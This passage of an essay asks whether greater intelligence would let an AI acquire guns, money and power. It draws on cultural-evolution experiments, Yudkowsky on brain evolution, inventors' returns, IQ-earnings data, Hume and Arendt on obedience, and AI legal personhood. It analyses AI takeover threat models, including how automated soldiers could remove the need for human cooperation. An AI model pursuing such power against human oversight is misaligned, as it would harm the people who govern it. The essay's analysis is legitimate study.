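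The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68 percent correct on the physical tests, and the orangutans got about 59 percent. On the social tests, the children got about 74 percent, and both kinds of ape got little more than a third. Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that young humans start with a special ability to learn from other people, rather than with more general intelligence. This ability gives them access to everything their group knows.

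Two features of the design weaken the comparison. Humans ran all the tests, so only the children were responding to a member of their own species. Two-year-olds are also a poor guide to what adults can do. Adults would easily beat chimpanzees at comparing quantities, but they have number words and years of schooling, which are part of accumulated knowledge. The study can't show how an adult without culture would do, and it would be unethical to raise someone that way to find out.

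### More heads, more tools

If knowledge accumulates through people learning from each other, larger populations should have more of it. They have more people to invent things, and a skill is less likely to die with its last expert. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010), in *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania*, tested this with ten pre-industrial island societies. They compared each society's population with the number of kinds of tools it used to get food from the sea. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71.

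So Hawaii had 250 times as many people but only five and a half times as many kinds of tools. A larger population was an advantage, with steeply diminishing returns. Population wasn't the only influence. Yap, with fewer than 5,000 people, had 43 kinds of tools, while Manus, with 13,000, had 28. Yap was in close contact with other islands and Manus was not, which fits the idea that the number of people one can learn from is what matters. But there are only ten cases, and the islands also differ in their fish and reefs, which may affect the tools people make.

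Later research is divided. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* that, among 40 groups of farmers and herders, larger populations had more varied and more complex toolkits. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) argued in *Population Size Does Not Explain Human Cultural Complexity* that the mathematical models linking population size to cultural complexity work only under implausible conditions, and that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence contradicts them.

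An experiment can vary group size while keeping the environment the same. *Bigger groups mean complex cultures* (Yong, 2013) describes one in which Maxime Derex and three colleagues had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students watched demonstrations of how to make an arrowhead and a fishing net, then earned points by making one or the other. A net earned more points but was harder to make. After each of 15 trials, a player could see how the others had scored and study one of their designs step by step. Most copies were worse than the original. In small groups, the nets became simpler over time and the arrowheads never improved. Larger groups were more likely to keep making nets, and they maintained the quality of the nets and improved the arrowheads, because they more often included somebody skilful enough to provide a good model.

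Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the larger groups had done *worse*. They argued that a group of sixteen is more likely than a pair to contain at least one net-maker even if its members learn nothing from each other, so the results should be compared with what chance alone would produce. Derex and colleagues (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, made that comparison with a different estimate, a 0.80 probability that a lone player would end up making the simple tool. The chance that a group of $n$ such players contains no net-maker is then $0.8^n$, which is 64 percent for a pair and under 3 percent for a group of sixteen. At the end of the game, eight pairs, five groups of four, two groups of eight and one group of sixteen were making only arrowheads, about as many as expected from these probabilities.

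Derex and colleagues say that they expected group size to work this way. Their reply defends that idea convincingly, but the result is more modest than "it's better to be social than smart", as the anthropologist Joseph Henrich put it to Yong. Larger groups were less likely to lose a difficult skill through bad luck. Individual players in larger groups were somewhat more likely to make nets, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

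Having more people to learn from can even hinder improvement. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) reports an experiment in which people improved paper planes over several experimental generations. Planes flew further when each person could see one predecessor's work, but failed to improve when people could see the work of two or four, perhaps because that was too much to keep in mind. People who saw one predecessor's plane did no better than people who practised alone.

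### A wheel that nobody quite understood

Accumulation might still need someone at every stage who is clever enough to see why an improvement works. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, using a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit at any of twelve positions, giving 20,736 possible wheels. French students worked in chains of five, and each had five attempts to make the wheel faster, so a chain tried only 25 wheels. Each student passed their last two settings and the resulting speeds to the next person.

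Two things determine how fast such a wheel covers the track. Weights near the hub make it easier to set spinning, and an off-centre balance can give it a better start. After their attempts, students took a test of their understanding, predicting which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. In the 14 chains that passed on only settings, the average speed of the final wheel rose from 123.6 metres an hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, against a maximum of about 154. The students' understanding did not improve over the same generations, with an average test score of 4.60 out of ten in the first and 4.47 in the fifth.

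In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for their successor. This made no noticeable difference to speed. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that mentioned both relevant factors, and 18 got one that mentioned neither. Those whose theory mentioned only one factor did better on questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other, partly because they stopped trying wheels that would have helped them learn about the other factor.

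Critics have questioned the measure of understanding. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg, and the wheels again got faster. They also graded the written theories, which improved over the first four generations, and found that people with better theories tended to make faster wheels. Scores on the test with pairs of wheels were related to neither the quality of the theories nor the speed of the wheels. They conclude that Derex's team trained people to build wheels and then tested them on comparing wheels, which is a different skill. They also describe an earlier version by François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon, who found that people came to understand the wheel better by working on it, even without help from a predecessor.

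Another problem is that the task is artificial. Participants moved sliders on a screen, and in Gothenburg many did not at first notice the real wheel in front of them. A bowmaker who bends the wood by hand gets far more information from each attempt.

These criticisms damage the claim that understanding played no part. They do less damage to the claim in the 2019 paper's title, that improvement doesn't require accurate understanding, since most of the French students had good wheels but wrong or partial theories. Even Derex and his colleagues say that the students tended to place the weights in sensible regions from the start, which sped up the improvement. So intelligence helped by narrowing down what was worth trying, but nobody had to be clever enough to design the best wheel.

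### Culture as something clever animals do

A defender of step 2 can accept nearly all of this and answer that culture is a mental achievement too. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), argues that humans evolved to live by reasoning about cause and effect, cooperating and talking, and that each of these made the others more valuable. Someone who knows how to poison an arrow, for example, gains more from that knowledge if they can trade it for a favour, and loses almost nothing by telling a friend. On this view, accumulated knowledge is what human intelligence produces when many people have it, so explaining guns by accumulated knowledge doesn't compete with explaining them by intelligence.

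Some experiments support him. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people and simple computer programs produce virtual objects. Human reasoning mattered a great deal for innovation, although groups made more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* reports a basket-making experiment and similarly credits causal reasoning with letting people plan a basket they had never made and refine it over later attempts.

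Understanding also becomes more important when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* discusses Henrich's example of manioc, a root that people in some societies prepare by a long traditional procedure without knowing what the steps are for. Copying the procedure works as long as conditions stay the same. But if a material runs out, somebody has to know what its step was for in order to find a substitute. An agent that understood more could therefore adapt old techniques to new settings where an imitator would fail.

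Pinker's reply defends step 2 but changes its meaning. Humans got guns and money by thinking only if "thinking" includes teaching, copying, remembering and arguing over many centuries. That is a fair use of the word, but the people who said that an AI would have no gun were talking about a single mind.

### Yudkowsky on the evolution of the brain

Yudkowsky (2013) discusses this objection at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which examines how much an AI would gain by using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, and looks to human evolution for evidence. His argument starts from the fact that the brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets an animal do the same thinking with less brain. If the animal already thinks well enough to outwit a deer, and further thinking brings no benefit, evolution should shrink the brain and free the energy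 for other uses. Similarly, a person whose rooms are already bright enough will use more efficient light bulbs to pay less for the same light.

But our ancestors' brains grew, to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's by Yudkowsky's figure. He infers that better mental "algorithms" made additional brain *more* worth having. He also notes that this large gain in ability did not require a hundredfold increase in brain size.

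The growth of human brains is decent evidence that thinking helped our ancestors leave more surviving offspring over millions of years, but it took place before anyone had guns or money. Bigger brains may also have helped because they were better at learning from other people, which would bring the argument back to Herrmann's toddlers. Yudkowsky himself concludes that there has been no strong pressure for larger brains in very recent evolution. He mentions narrow birth canals as one possible limit, which an AI wouldn't have.

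He then considers arguments on both sides about the one-time step that Vinding would later stress. Credit for nuclear weapons has to be divided among larger populations, writing and better brains, so giving more to one leaves less for the others. Against this, he imagines chimpanzees whose brains are wired together so that skills pass directly between them. They would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years, so communication isn't enough without individual intelligence. But once a species shares knowledge at all, sharing it perfectly might add little. On some assumptions, a thousand perfect sharers would lose to a hundred million people who share only 1 percent of what they know.

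He concludes that humans have crossed real thresholds, but that such a young species is unlikely to have crossed all the important ones. He writes that every gain is in a sense a one-time gain, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice. He also asks why the printing press seems to have brought larger returns than speech or writing if the big step had already happened. The example does count against Vinding, because printing only sped up an accumulation of knowledge that was already under way, and a great deal still followed. But printing worked without changing anybody's brain, so it is better evidence for the value of spreading knowledge than for the value of a more intelligent mind.

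### What an AI would inherit

The timing objection is much weaker against an AI trained on human writing than against a human born 50,000 years ago, because the AI doesn't have to rediscover saltpetre or double-entry bookkeeping. A reader in the LessWrong discussion calls this a "culture overhang" and remarks that somebody who had today's training programs and computers in 1950 might not have got much out of them, since there was no internet to train on. The AI starts from the knowledge people have accumulated, so some of what looks like its intelligence is that knowledge. People can draw on it too, so the AI's advantage over them would have to come from absorbing far more of it than anyone can read in a lifetime, and from connecting parts of it that no single person knows.

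Writing also leaves out some of what people know. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist, for example, can't explain how to balance well enough for a beginner to ride from the explanation alone. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found that nobody had built a working one from published articles alone. Those who succeeded had dealt with people who already had one.

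Sometimes nobody ever had the missing knowledge. American weapons makers stopped producing Fogbank, a classified material for nuclear warheads, and tried to start again years later. They had kept some records and built a new plant, but the material came out wrong. Los Alamos National Laboratory explained why in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. The material depended on an impurity that the original process had left in one of the ingredients, and the new plant's better cleaning had removed it. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so no amount of reading would have revealed it. A very intelligent reader might have guessed that purity was worth investigating, but would still have had to make some Fogbank to test the guess.

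An AI could have an advantage at a later stage, when a skill is passed on. A human expert needs years to pass on a skill that she can't put into words, and her apprentice gets only an imperfect version of it. A neural network stores its skills as numbers, and its owner can copy those numbers exactly, even if nobody understands them. One robot would still have to spoil some metal while learning to cast a gun barrel, but its owner could then copy the skill to a thousand others of the same design in an afternoon.

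## Intelligence and power among individuals and nations

For the strong conclusion to hold, whoever invents a new tool, such as a steam engine or a bomb, has to end up controlling it. Among humans this often doesn't happen. Researchers have good statistics on how closely intelligence correlates with income and rank, and more disputed ones on how it correlates with the wealth of nations.

### What inventors keep

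Richard Trevithick, Patel's example of an inventor who died poor, was a Cornish engineer who patented a high-pressure steam engine in 1802. Earlier engines, including James Watt's, ran on steam at little more than atmospheric pressure and were enormous. Trevithick's was small enough to put on wheels, and in 1804 one of his locomotives pulled ten tons of iron and about seventy men along a track in Wales. He made very little money from the invention. He later spent about ten years in South America, where he tried to drain silver mines with his engines and lost his money during the wars of independence. After he came home in 1827, he asked Parliament for a reward and got nothing. He died in 1833 and, according to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, lies in an unmarked pauper's grave.

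Nothing suggests that Watt made more money from steam than Trevithick because he was more intelligent. Watt had a wealthy partner, the manufacturer Matthew Boulton, and a patent that Parliament extended until 1800. Their firm charged mine owners a third of what its engines saved them on coal. Trevithick didn't patent the improved pumping engine he built in 1812, and other Cornish engineers copied and improved it.

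In a 2004 working paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated the average share of an innovation's total value that goes to the innovator as extra profit, and the share that goes to everyone else, mainly as lower prices. He compared productivity with prices and profits in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators at first keep about 7 percent of the gain, and judged that this profit then shrinks by about 20 percent a year as competitors catch up.

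A simplified calculation shows how the two numbers combine. Suppose an invention saves the economy a fixed sum every year from now on. The innovator keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of the saving at first, and that profit decays at rate $\lambda$. If money in the future counts for less at a discount rate $r$, the innovator's share of the total value is

$$\frac{\alpha/(r+\lambda)}{1/r} = \frac{\alpha r}{r+\lambda}.$$

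With $\alpha = 0.07$, $\lambda = 0.20$ and a discount rate of 9 percent, innovators capture about 2.2 percent of the value, which matches Nordhaus's estimate, and the rest goes to other people. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus extended the analysis to major industries and again concluded that innovators capture only a tiny fraction.

Two percent of something very valuable can still be a fortune, and some innovators keep far more than the average. Nordhaus measured the profits of firms, so a salaried engineer may get even less. His estimate applies to inventions sold in competitive markets, so we can learn little from it about an inventor who keeps a weapon secret and uses it. But anyone who keeps an invention secret has to build it without much outside help, which is hard if it needs a factory.

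### The physicists and the bomb

The atomic bomb is a better test of control, since the aim was not to make money. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In 1939 he helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons. By 1945 he was working on the American bomb project in Chicago, where he and some colleagues had begun to worry about what the government would do with the weapon.

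In June 1945 a committee of seven Chicago scientists, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, sent the government the Franck Report. They argued that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would start an arms race and make it harder to agree on international control of the bomb. They proposed demonstrating it to representatives of many countries in a desert or on a barren island. A few days later, a panel of four leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military questions.

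Szilard then organised a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Seventy scientists had signed it by 17 July. They sent it through official channels, where it moved slowly, and Truman apparently never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

These scientists were among the most intelligent people alive, by almost anyone's definition, and they had made the most powerful weapon in history, but the decision about its use still belonged to people whose authority others recognised. The example is limited, because the scientists disagreed with one another and most weren't trying to take control. They would also have had more leverage in 1943, when the project could not have continued without them, than in July 1945, when the army nearly had its bombs. One physicist, Klaus Fuchs, couldn't decide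 how the American bomb was used, but he helped end the American monopoly by passing details of the design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

### What test scores predict

Famous cases can mislead, because we hear about brilliant people who died poor but rarely about average people who did. Studies of test scores avoid this problem by following large numbers of ordinary people. Strenze (2015), in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, reports the results of his 2007 meta-analysis of longitudinal studies on how intelligence test scores relate to education, occupation and income.

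The results are correlations. A correlation is 0 if knowing one thing gives no help in predicting the other along a straight line, and 1 if they rise together perfectly. The last column of the table translates each correlation into a bet. If we pick two people at random, it gives the chance that the one with the higher test score also has the better outcome. (The translation assumes that both quantities follow bell curves, which is only roughly true of income.)

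| Outcome | Correlation with test score | Studies | People | Chance that the higher scorer is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.56 | 59 | 84,828 | 69% |
| Occupation | 0.43 | 45 | 72,290 | 64% |
| Income | 0.20 | 31 | 58,758 | 56% |

If two people were picked at random, the one with the higher test score would have the higher income 56 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. On average, a person who scored one standard deviation above the mean (15 points on an IQ scale) would have an income only a fifth of a standard deviation above the mean. But income is hard to predict from anything. Its correlation with parental income is also 0.20, and its correlation with education is only 0.29.

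Strenze lists results from other researchers' meta-analyses on outcomes more closely related to power. Intelligence has a correlation of 0.25 with becoming the leader of a group, and a leader's intelligence has a correlation of 0.33 with the group's productivity. The correlation between intelligence and success in negotiation is only 0.07, though this comes from five studies with 862 people.

The correlations don't establish that intelligence causes the success. Strenze describes three explanations. High scorers may be better at solving problems in life as well as on paper. They may also come from families whose money and education raised both their scores and their incomes. Or schools and employers may use the tests to decide whom to admit or hire. He concludes that ability and background both matter, because scores still predict success among people whose parents had similar education,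 jobs and incomes. He found little direct research on the third explanation.

*The effect of early cognitive ability on earnings over the life-cycle* (Falch and Sandgren, 2008) used scores from age ten, before people had chosen their own schooling, and found that most of the financial return to early ability comes through education. An intelligent person whom no school would admit might therefore lose much of that return.

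The tests also leave out social skills such as charm, so intelligence in the broad sense may matter more than the scores suggest. The Finnish army gives conscripts a second test with 218 yes-or-no questions about traits such as self-confidence and motivation to lead. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) found that scores on this test rise with earnings in much the same way as cognitive test scores do.

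### Income, wealth and the very top

The argument from guns and money is arguably more about wealth than income, since people can use what they own to acquire other things. Zagorsky (2007), in *Do you have to be smart to be rich?*, examined both using a long-running survey of Americans who were by then in their forties. After controlling for various other differences between people, he found that each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year, but he found no statistically distinguishable relationship between IQ and wealth.

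Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), a press release about the research, gives the sample as 7,403 people. In it, Zagorsky suggests that high scorers may save less of what they earn. Among people with IQs above 125, 6 percent had reached the limit on a credit card. His conclusion that intelligence is no factor in explaining wealth is too strong, because a study that compares people with similar jobs and schooling leaves out some of the ways intelligence could have made them wealthy.

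The highest earners matter more for an argument about power. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on the test the army gave them as teenagers. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. The researchers' explanation, given in a University of Amsterdam press release (2023), is that luck and family background probably matter a great deal at this level.

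Terviö looked for the same plateau in Finland, where the army's test and the earnings records are similar to Sweden's, and didn't find it. Average scores there rose faster near the top of the earnings range. He, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg later found the same pattern in both Finland and Norway, using data on more than 350,000 men from each country. The abstract of their paper appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). Terviö has suggested that Sweden and Finland may differ in how they classify business owners' income, or in how hard future top earners tried on the test, but he calls the disagreement a mystery.

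The two sides disagree more about the shape of the curve relating intelligence scores to earnings than about its height. In Finland and Norway, the top 1 percent of earners score about one standard deviation above men with middling earnings, and the Swedish plateau is at a similar level, which about one person in six reaches or exceeds. Even in Finland, only 29 percent of the top earners are in the highest of the army's nine score bands.

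A plateau in average scores also doesn't mean that extra intelligence stops raising earnings. Keuschnigg and his colleagues grouped men by wage and compared the groups' average scores. To study the effect of intelligence, one would instead compare average earnings at each score. The two methods can give different results because a few very high wages may go to people with ordinary scores for reasons unrelated to ability. When Terviö sorted Finnish men by score, average earnings rose across the whole range of scores.

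Chief executives show a similar pattern. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018), Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer used army test results for more than a million Swedish men and looked at who later ran companies. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 percent for cognitive ability, and in the top 5 percent on a combination of cognitive ability, other personal traits and height. That cognitive score is well above average but not rare. Among a million men, 170,000 would score at least that high, far more than the number of large companies in Sweden.

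Politicians are closer still to what people ordinarily mean by powerful. Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues found in *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017) that elected Swedish politicians scored above the population average, and that members of parliament scored higher than local councillors. But according to Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works, differences in prestige among people in high-ranking jobs, such as lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament, are unrelated to their test scores.

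Intelligence seems to work partly like an entry requirement. In Finland and Norway, almost no top earners have the lowest scores, while some men with high scores earn very little. A reader asked Patel whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president, and was probably right to expect a no. But whether someone who meets the requirement gets the position depends on many other things.

Test scores are a better guide to who invents things. In Finnish patent research cited by Terviö, about 7 percent of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test were inventors, compared with fewer than 1 percent of men below the median. This partly supports step 4, the claim that more intelligence brings more tools. It also fits Nordhaus's estimate, since an invention can be worth a great deal without making its inventor one of the richest people in the country.

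### Jones on nations

If inventors keep so little of the value they create, other people must be getting the rest. The economist Garett Jones builds on a similar idea in *Hive Mind* (2015) and argues that a nation's average intelligence matters much more for its prosperity than a person's own intelligence does for theirs. One extra IQ point goes with about 1 percent higher wages within a country, while one extra point in a country's average IQ goes with roughly 6 percent higher income per person.

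Jones attributes the difference to spillovers, the benefits that one person's intelligence brings to other people. People with higher scores tend to be more patient, so they save more, and their savings pay for machines that other people use. They may also vote for better policies, and they seem to cooperate more. Jones compared experiments from 1959 to 2003 in which students repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test.

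Universities differ in many ways besides their students' scores, but later experiments support Jones. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) split participants into groups with higher and lower scores on a reasoning test and had them play within their group. Both kinds of group cooperated about equally at first. The higher-scoring groups then came close to full cooperation, while cooperation declined in the others.

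Teamwork can produce spillovers even when nobody is tempted to cheat. The economist Michael Kremer called his 1993 model of this the O-ring theory, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a product works only if ten people each do their task correctly. If each succeeds with probability 0.90, the product works with probability $0.90^{10}$, or about 35 percent. Replacing one of them with someone who succeeds with probability 0.95 raises this to about 37 percent, making the team about 6 percent more productive. If all ten improve to 0.95, it rises to about 60 percent, making the team 72 percent more productive, which is more than ten times the gain from one better worker.

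Patel applies Jones's idea to the inventor Trevithick, who got very little himself, but Britain had many people like him and was able to build an empire. This is plausible, but nobody gave intelligence tests to eighteenth-century Britons or their rivals, so we can't tell whether Britons were more intelligent. Britain may have had more coal, better patent laws or, as Hoffman argued about guns, rulers with stronger reasons to spend on war.

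The modern data have serious problems too. Many comparisons use the national IQ figures that Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen published in *IQ and the Wealth of Nations* (2002). They had test results for only 81 countries and filled in about a hundred more from the scores of neighbouring countries. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2010) found that Lynn chose African studies unsystematically and left out many with higher scores. Rebecca Sear (2022) pointed out that in later versions of the dataset, the figure for Angola came from 19 people and the one for Eritrea from children in orphanages. Jones also relies on international school tests, which have better samples but measure teaching as well as ability.

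Even perfect scores wouldn't show whether intelligence creates wealth, because wealth can also raise scores by paying for schools, food and medicine. Terviö reports that the average Finnish conscript born in 1962 scored 5.05 on the army's nine-point scale, and that the average had reached 5.87 by the time the army reset the scale in 1996. Each point is half a standard deviation, so the gain equals about 6 IQ points in less than fifteen years. Genes could hardly have changed in that time, so better schooling, better health or more practice with tests must have raised the scores. A richer country can provide more of all three.

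Institutions matter as well. Korea was a single country until 1945, and income per person in the South is now many times that in the North. Hunger may have lowered test performance in the North, but explaining why the two economies diverged doesn't require a difference in intelligence.

Jones has reasonably good experimental evidence that intelligence helps groups cooperate. The figure of 6 percent per point is much weaker evidence, because it includes the effects of everything that differs between countries with high and low scores. If the spillovers are real, they support a version of the strong conclusion for groups. A large group of intelligent agents that worked together and kept the benefits among themselves might do far better than studies of individuals suggest.

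### Humans, lions and the restricted range

Some readers of Patel's essay replied that evidence about people is the wrong kind. One Dwarkesh Podcast reader wrote that humans have to rely on one another because they are all very similar in intelligence, and that a superintelligent AI would not have to. Another asked whether comparing humans with lions might be better. On this view, test scores predict income weakly because people differ very little from one another in intelligence compared with how much they differ from other animals or a future AI.

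Statisticians call this restriction of range, and it is a real effect. Suppose the correlation between intelligence and some outcome is $r$ among people. Now imagine a population in which intelligence varies $k$ times as much, while each extra unit of it has the same effect and everything else varies as before. The new correlation is

$$R = \frac{kr}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(k^2 - 1)}}.$$

If $r$ is 0.20, the correlation Strenze found for income, and $k$ is 10, then $R$ is about 0.90. A relationship barely noticeable among people would become very hard to miss. So a weak correlation among people is poor evidence that a much larger difference in intelligence would have little effect on power.

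But the formula assumes that each extra unit of intelligence keeps having the same effect, which nobody has observed beyond the human range. If wheat fields all receive between 100 and 110 kilograms of nitrogen fertiliser per hectare, their yields will differ mostly because of soil and rain, so fertiliser will seem to matter very little. Adding some unfertilised fields to the comparison would show that it matters a lot. But a farmer would be wrong to conclude that a thousand kilograms would give a spectacular harvest, because that much would damage the crop.

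Comparing humans with lions, like adding the unfertilised fields, extends the range downwards. It supports the claim that having human intelligence, rather than much less, matters a great deal, although humans also have inherited tools and large groups, so even this comparison doesn't isolate intelligence. An AI more intelligent than people would extend the range upwards, where there are no observations yet. The Finnish and Norwegian results give mild support to the view that the effect would continue, because earnings and scores go together most strongly near the top. But those results include nobody beyond the most intelligent men in two small countries.

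The choice of curve matters enormously outside the observed range. Suppose a person with an IQ of 100 earns $50,000 a year, and compare a rule that adds $500 for each extra point with one that adds 1 percent. At an IQ of 115, the first rule predicts $57,500 and the second about $58,000, and it would take a very large study to tell them apart. IQ scores come from ranking people against each other, so a score of 1,000 has no real meaning, but if we assign it to an AI anyway, the first rule predicts an income of $500,000, about what a well-paid surgeon earns, and the second predicts about $387 million, which would be among the highest incomes in the world.

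## How guns and money depend on other people

If an AI earned $387 million, it would have an entry in a bank's records, which would be worth something only while the bank honoured it and other people accepted the money as payment. Guns depend on other people less directly, because a bullet works regardless of what anyone believes. But controlling a country takes many guns, and a ruler needs other people to carry them.

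### What makes a banknote money

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle treats money as an institutional fact, meaning one that holds only because people collectively accept it. Who owns a house is another. Brute facts, such as the presence of snow on top of Mount Everest, would hold even if there were no people. Institutional facts have the form "X counts as Y in C", where X is a thing, Y is a status and C is a context. For example, a piece of paper from a particular government press counts as a five-dollar bill in the United States.

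Searle imagines a tribe that surrounds its huts with a wall too high for strangers to climb. Over the years the wall crumbles into a line of stones that anyone could step over, but the stones still keep strangers out if people on both sides treat them as a boundary. A banknote is like the line of stones because it works only if people accept it, whereas a gun is more like the wall.

On the evening of 8 November 2016, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced on television that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. These notes made up about 86 percent of the value of India's cash. They were physically unchanged the next morning, but shops could refuse them. People had until the end of December to deposit old notes in a bank, and by the Reserve Bank's count more than 99 percent of the money came back. Most holders kept their wealth, but only because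 the government chose to let them deposit the old notes.

Even a heavily armed state can lose access to its money. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia could not use its nuclear weapons to make foreign banks carry out its payments.

A small calculation shows why cleverness doesn't free anyone from this dependence. A baker values a loaf at 8 rupees. A customer offers a note that will buy her goods worth 10 rupees if the next trader takes it, and nothing otherwise. If she expects the next trader to take it with probability $p$, she gains by accepting when

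$$10p > 8, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 0.8.$$

If all the traders expect the note to be accepted, they all accept it. If they put the probability of acceptance at 0.7, they all refuse it and it becomes worthless. Either way, they turn out to be right. The most intelligent baker in the country does what the other bakers do, because her best choice depends on what everyone else will do. She might notice a day early that confidence was falling and spend her notes in time, but being able to change everyone's expectations at once with an announcement would help her far more.

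### Who carries the guns

David Hume was surprised by how easily a few people govern many. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), he reasons that the governed always have force on their side, so their rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". Hume uses "opinion" to mean people's belief that a government benefits them and that it has a right to rule. A Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects against their will, but he had to lead his own guards by their opinion.

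The men who tried to seize power in the Soviet Union in August 1991 included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. They formally commanded millions of armed people, and they sent tanks into Moscow. But the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out, some tank crews switched to his side, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

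The baker's calculation shows that guards don't have to approve of the ruler to obey him, though Hume's word "opinion" may suggest that they do. A soldier who refuses an order alone may be shot. If most of his comrades refuse too, he is fairly safe, and obeying may be the greater risk. So a ruler whom every guard privately despises can survive for decades, as long as each guard expects the others to obey. Rule by force is therefore sturdier than Hume's remark suggests, but it can fail within days if the guards stop expecting one another to obey.

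Hannah Arendt distinguished power from violence more sharply in *On Violence* (1970). She uses "power" for people's ability to act together, which belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group stays together. Violence depends on implements such as guns. She accepts that a gun gets instant obedience, but denies that power in her sense can grow out of it. This is partly a choice of words, because a robber does have power over his victim in Weber's sense of getting his way against resistance. Her factual claim is that large-scale violence needs a group behind it, since even a ruler who relies on torture needs secret police and informers.

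Arendt allowed one exception for robot soldiers, which she wrote could remove the human factor and let one man with a push button destroy anyone he pleased. Hume's emperor would then no longer need his guards' good opinion. Today's drones still need people to supply batteries and repair broken parts, so their owner needs the cooperation of mechanics instead of soldiers. If machines could do the mechanics' work too, the argument from obedience would be much weaker.

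### Authority and trust

Patel's view that power comes mostly from authority and trust is close to Hume's. In Patel's example, Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him a great deal of authority. A new American president gains command of the armed forces at noon on inauguration day with no change in intelligence.

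Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have given people the wrong intuitions, because their designers made them to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. In Diplomacy, players negotiate as the great powers of Europe before the First World War and then write orders for their armies. Players often make promises and betray each other, but the game leaves out Hume's problem because the armies always try to carry out their orders.

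Patel's account fits how presidents hold power better than how they get it. Winning a nomination and an election takes skill, much of it mental, so intelligence could be one way to acquire authority and trust. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. Such firms would need customers, bank accounts and enforceable contracts, so their success would depend heavily on what the law lets an AI do.

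### What an AI can own and sign

To buy a machine tool, an AI would need to hold money, make a contract with the seller and have some legal remedy if the seller didn't deliver. The law lets humans and companies do this because both have legal personhood, the standing to hold rights and duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs Be People Too* lists owning property, suing and opening a bank account among the rights, and paying taxes and keeping contracts among the duties.

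According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (September 2026), American law does not recognise AI systems as persons with rights of their own, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws to keep it that way. The Oklahoma House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, as reported in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A bill introduced in the Missouri House of Representatives would bar AI systems from owning land, intellectual property or financial accounts, and would void any appointment of an AI as a company director. The laws already in force mainly prevent judges from granting AI systems rights, and they make little immediate difference because AI systems had none to begin with.

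The law lets an AI act for somebody else. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no human has looked at it, but the contract binds the people or companies that use the programs. A Canadian tribunal took the same approach in 2024, after an Air Canada chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay the passenger.

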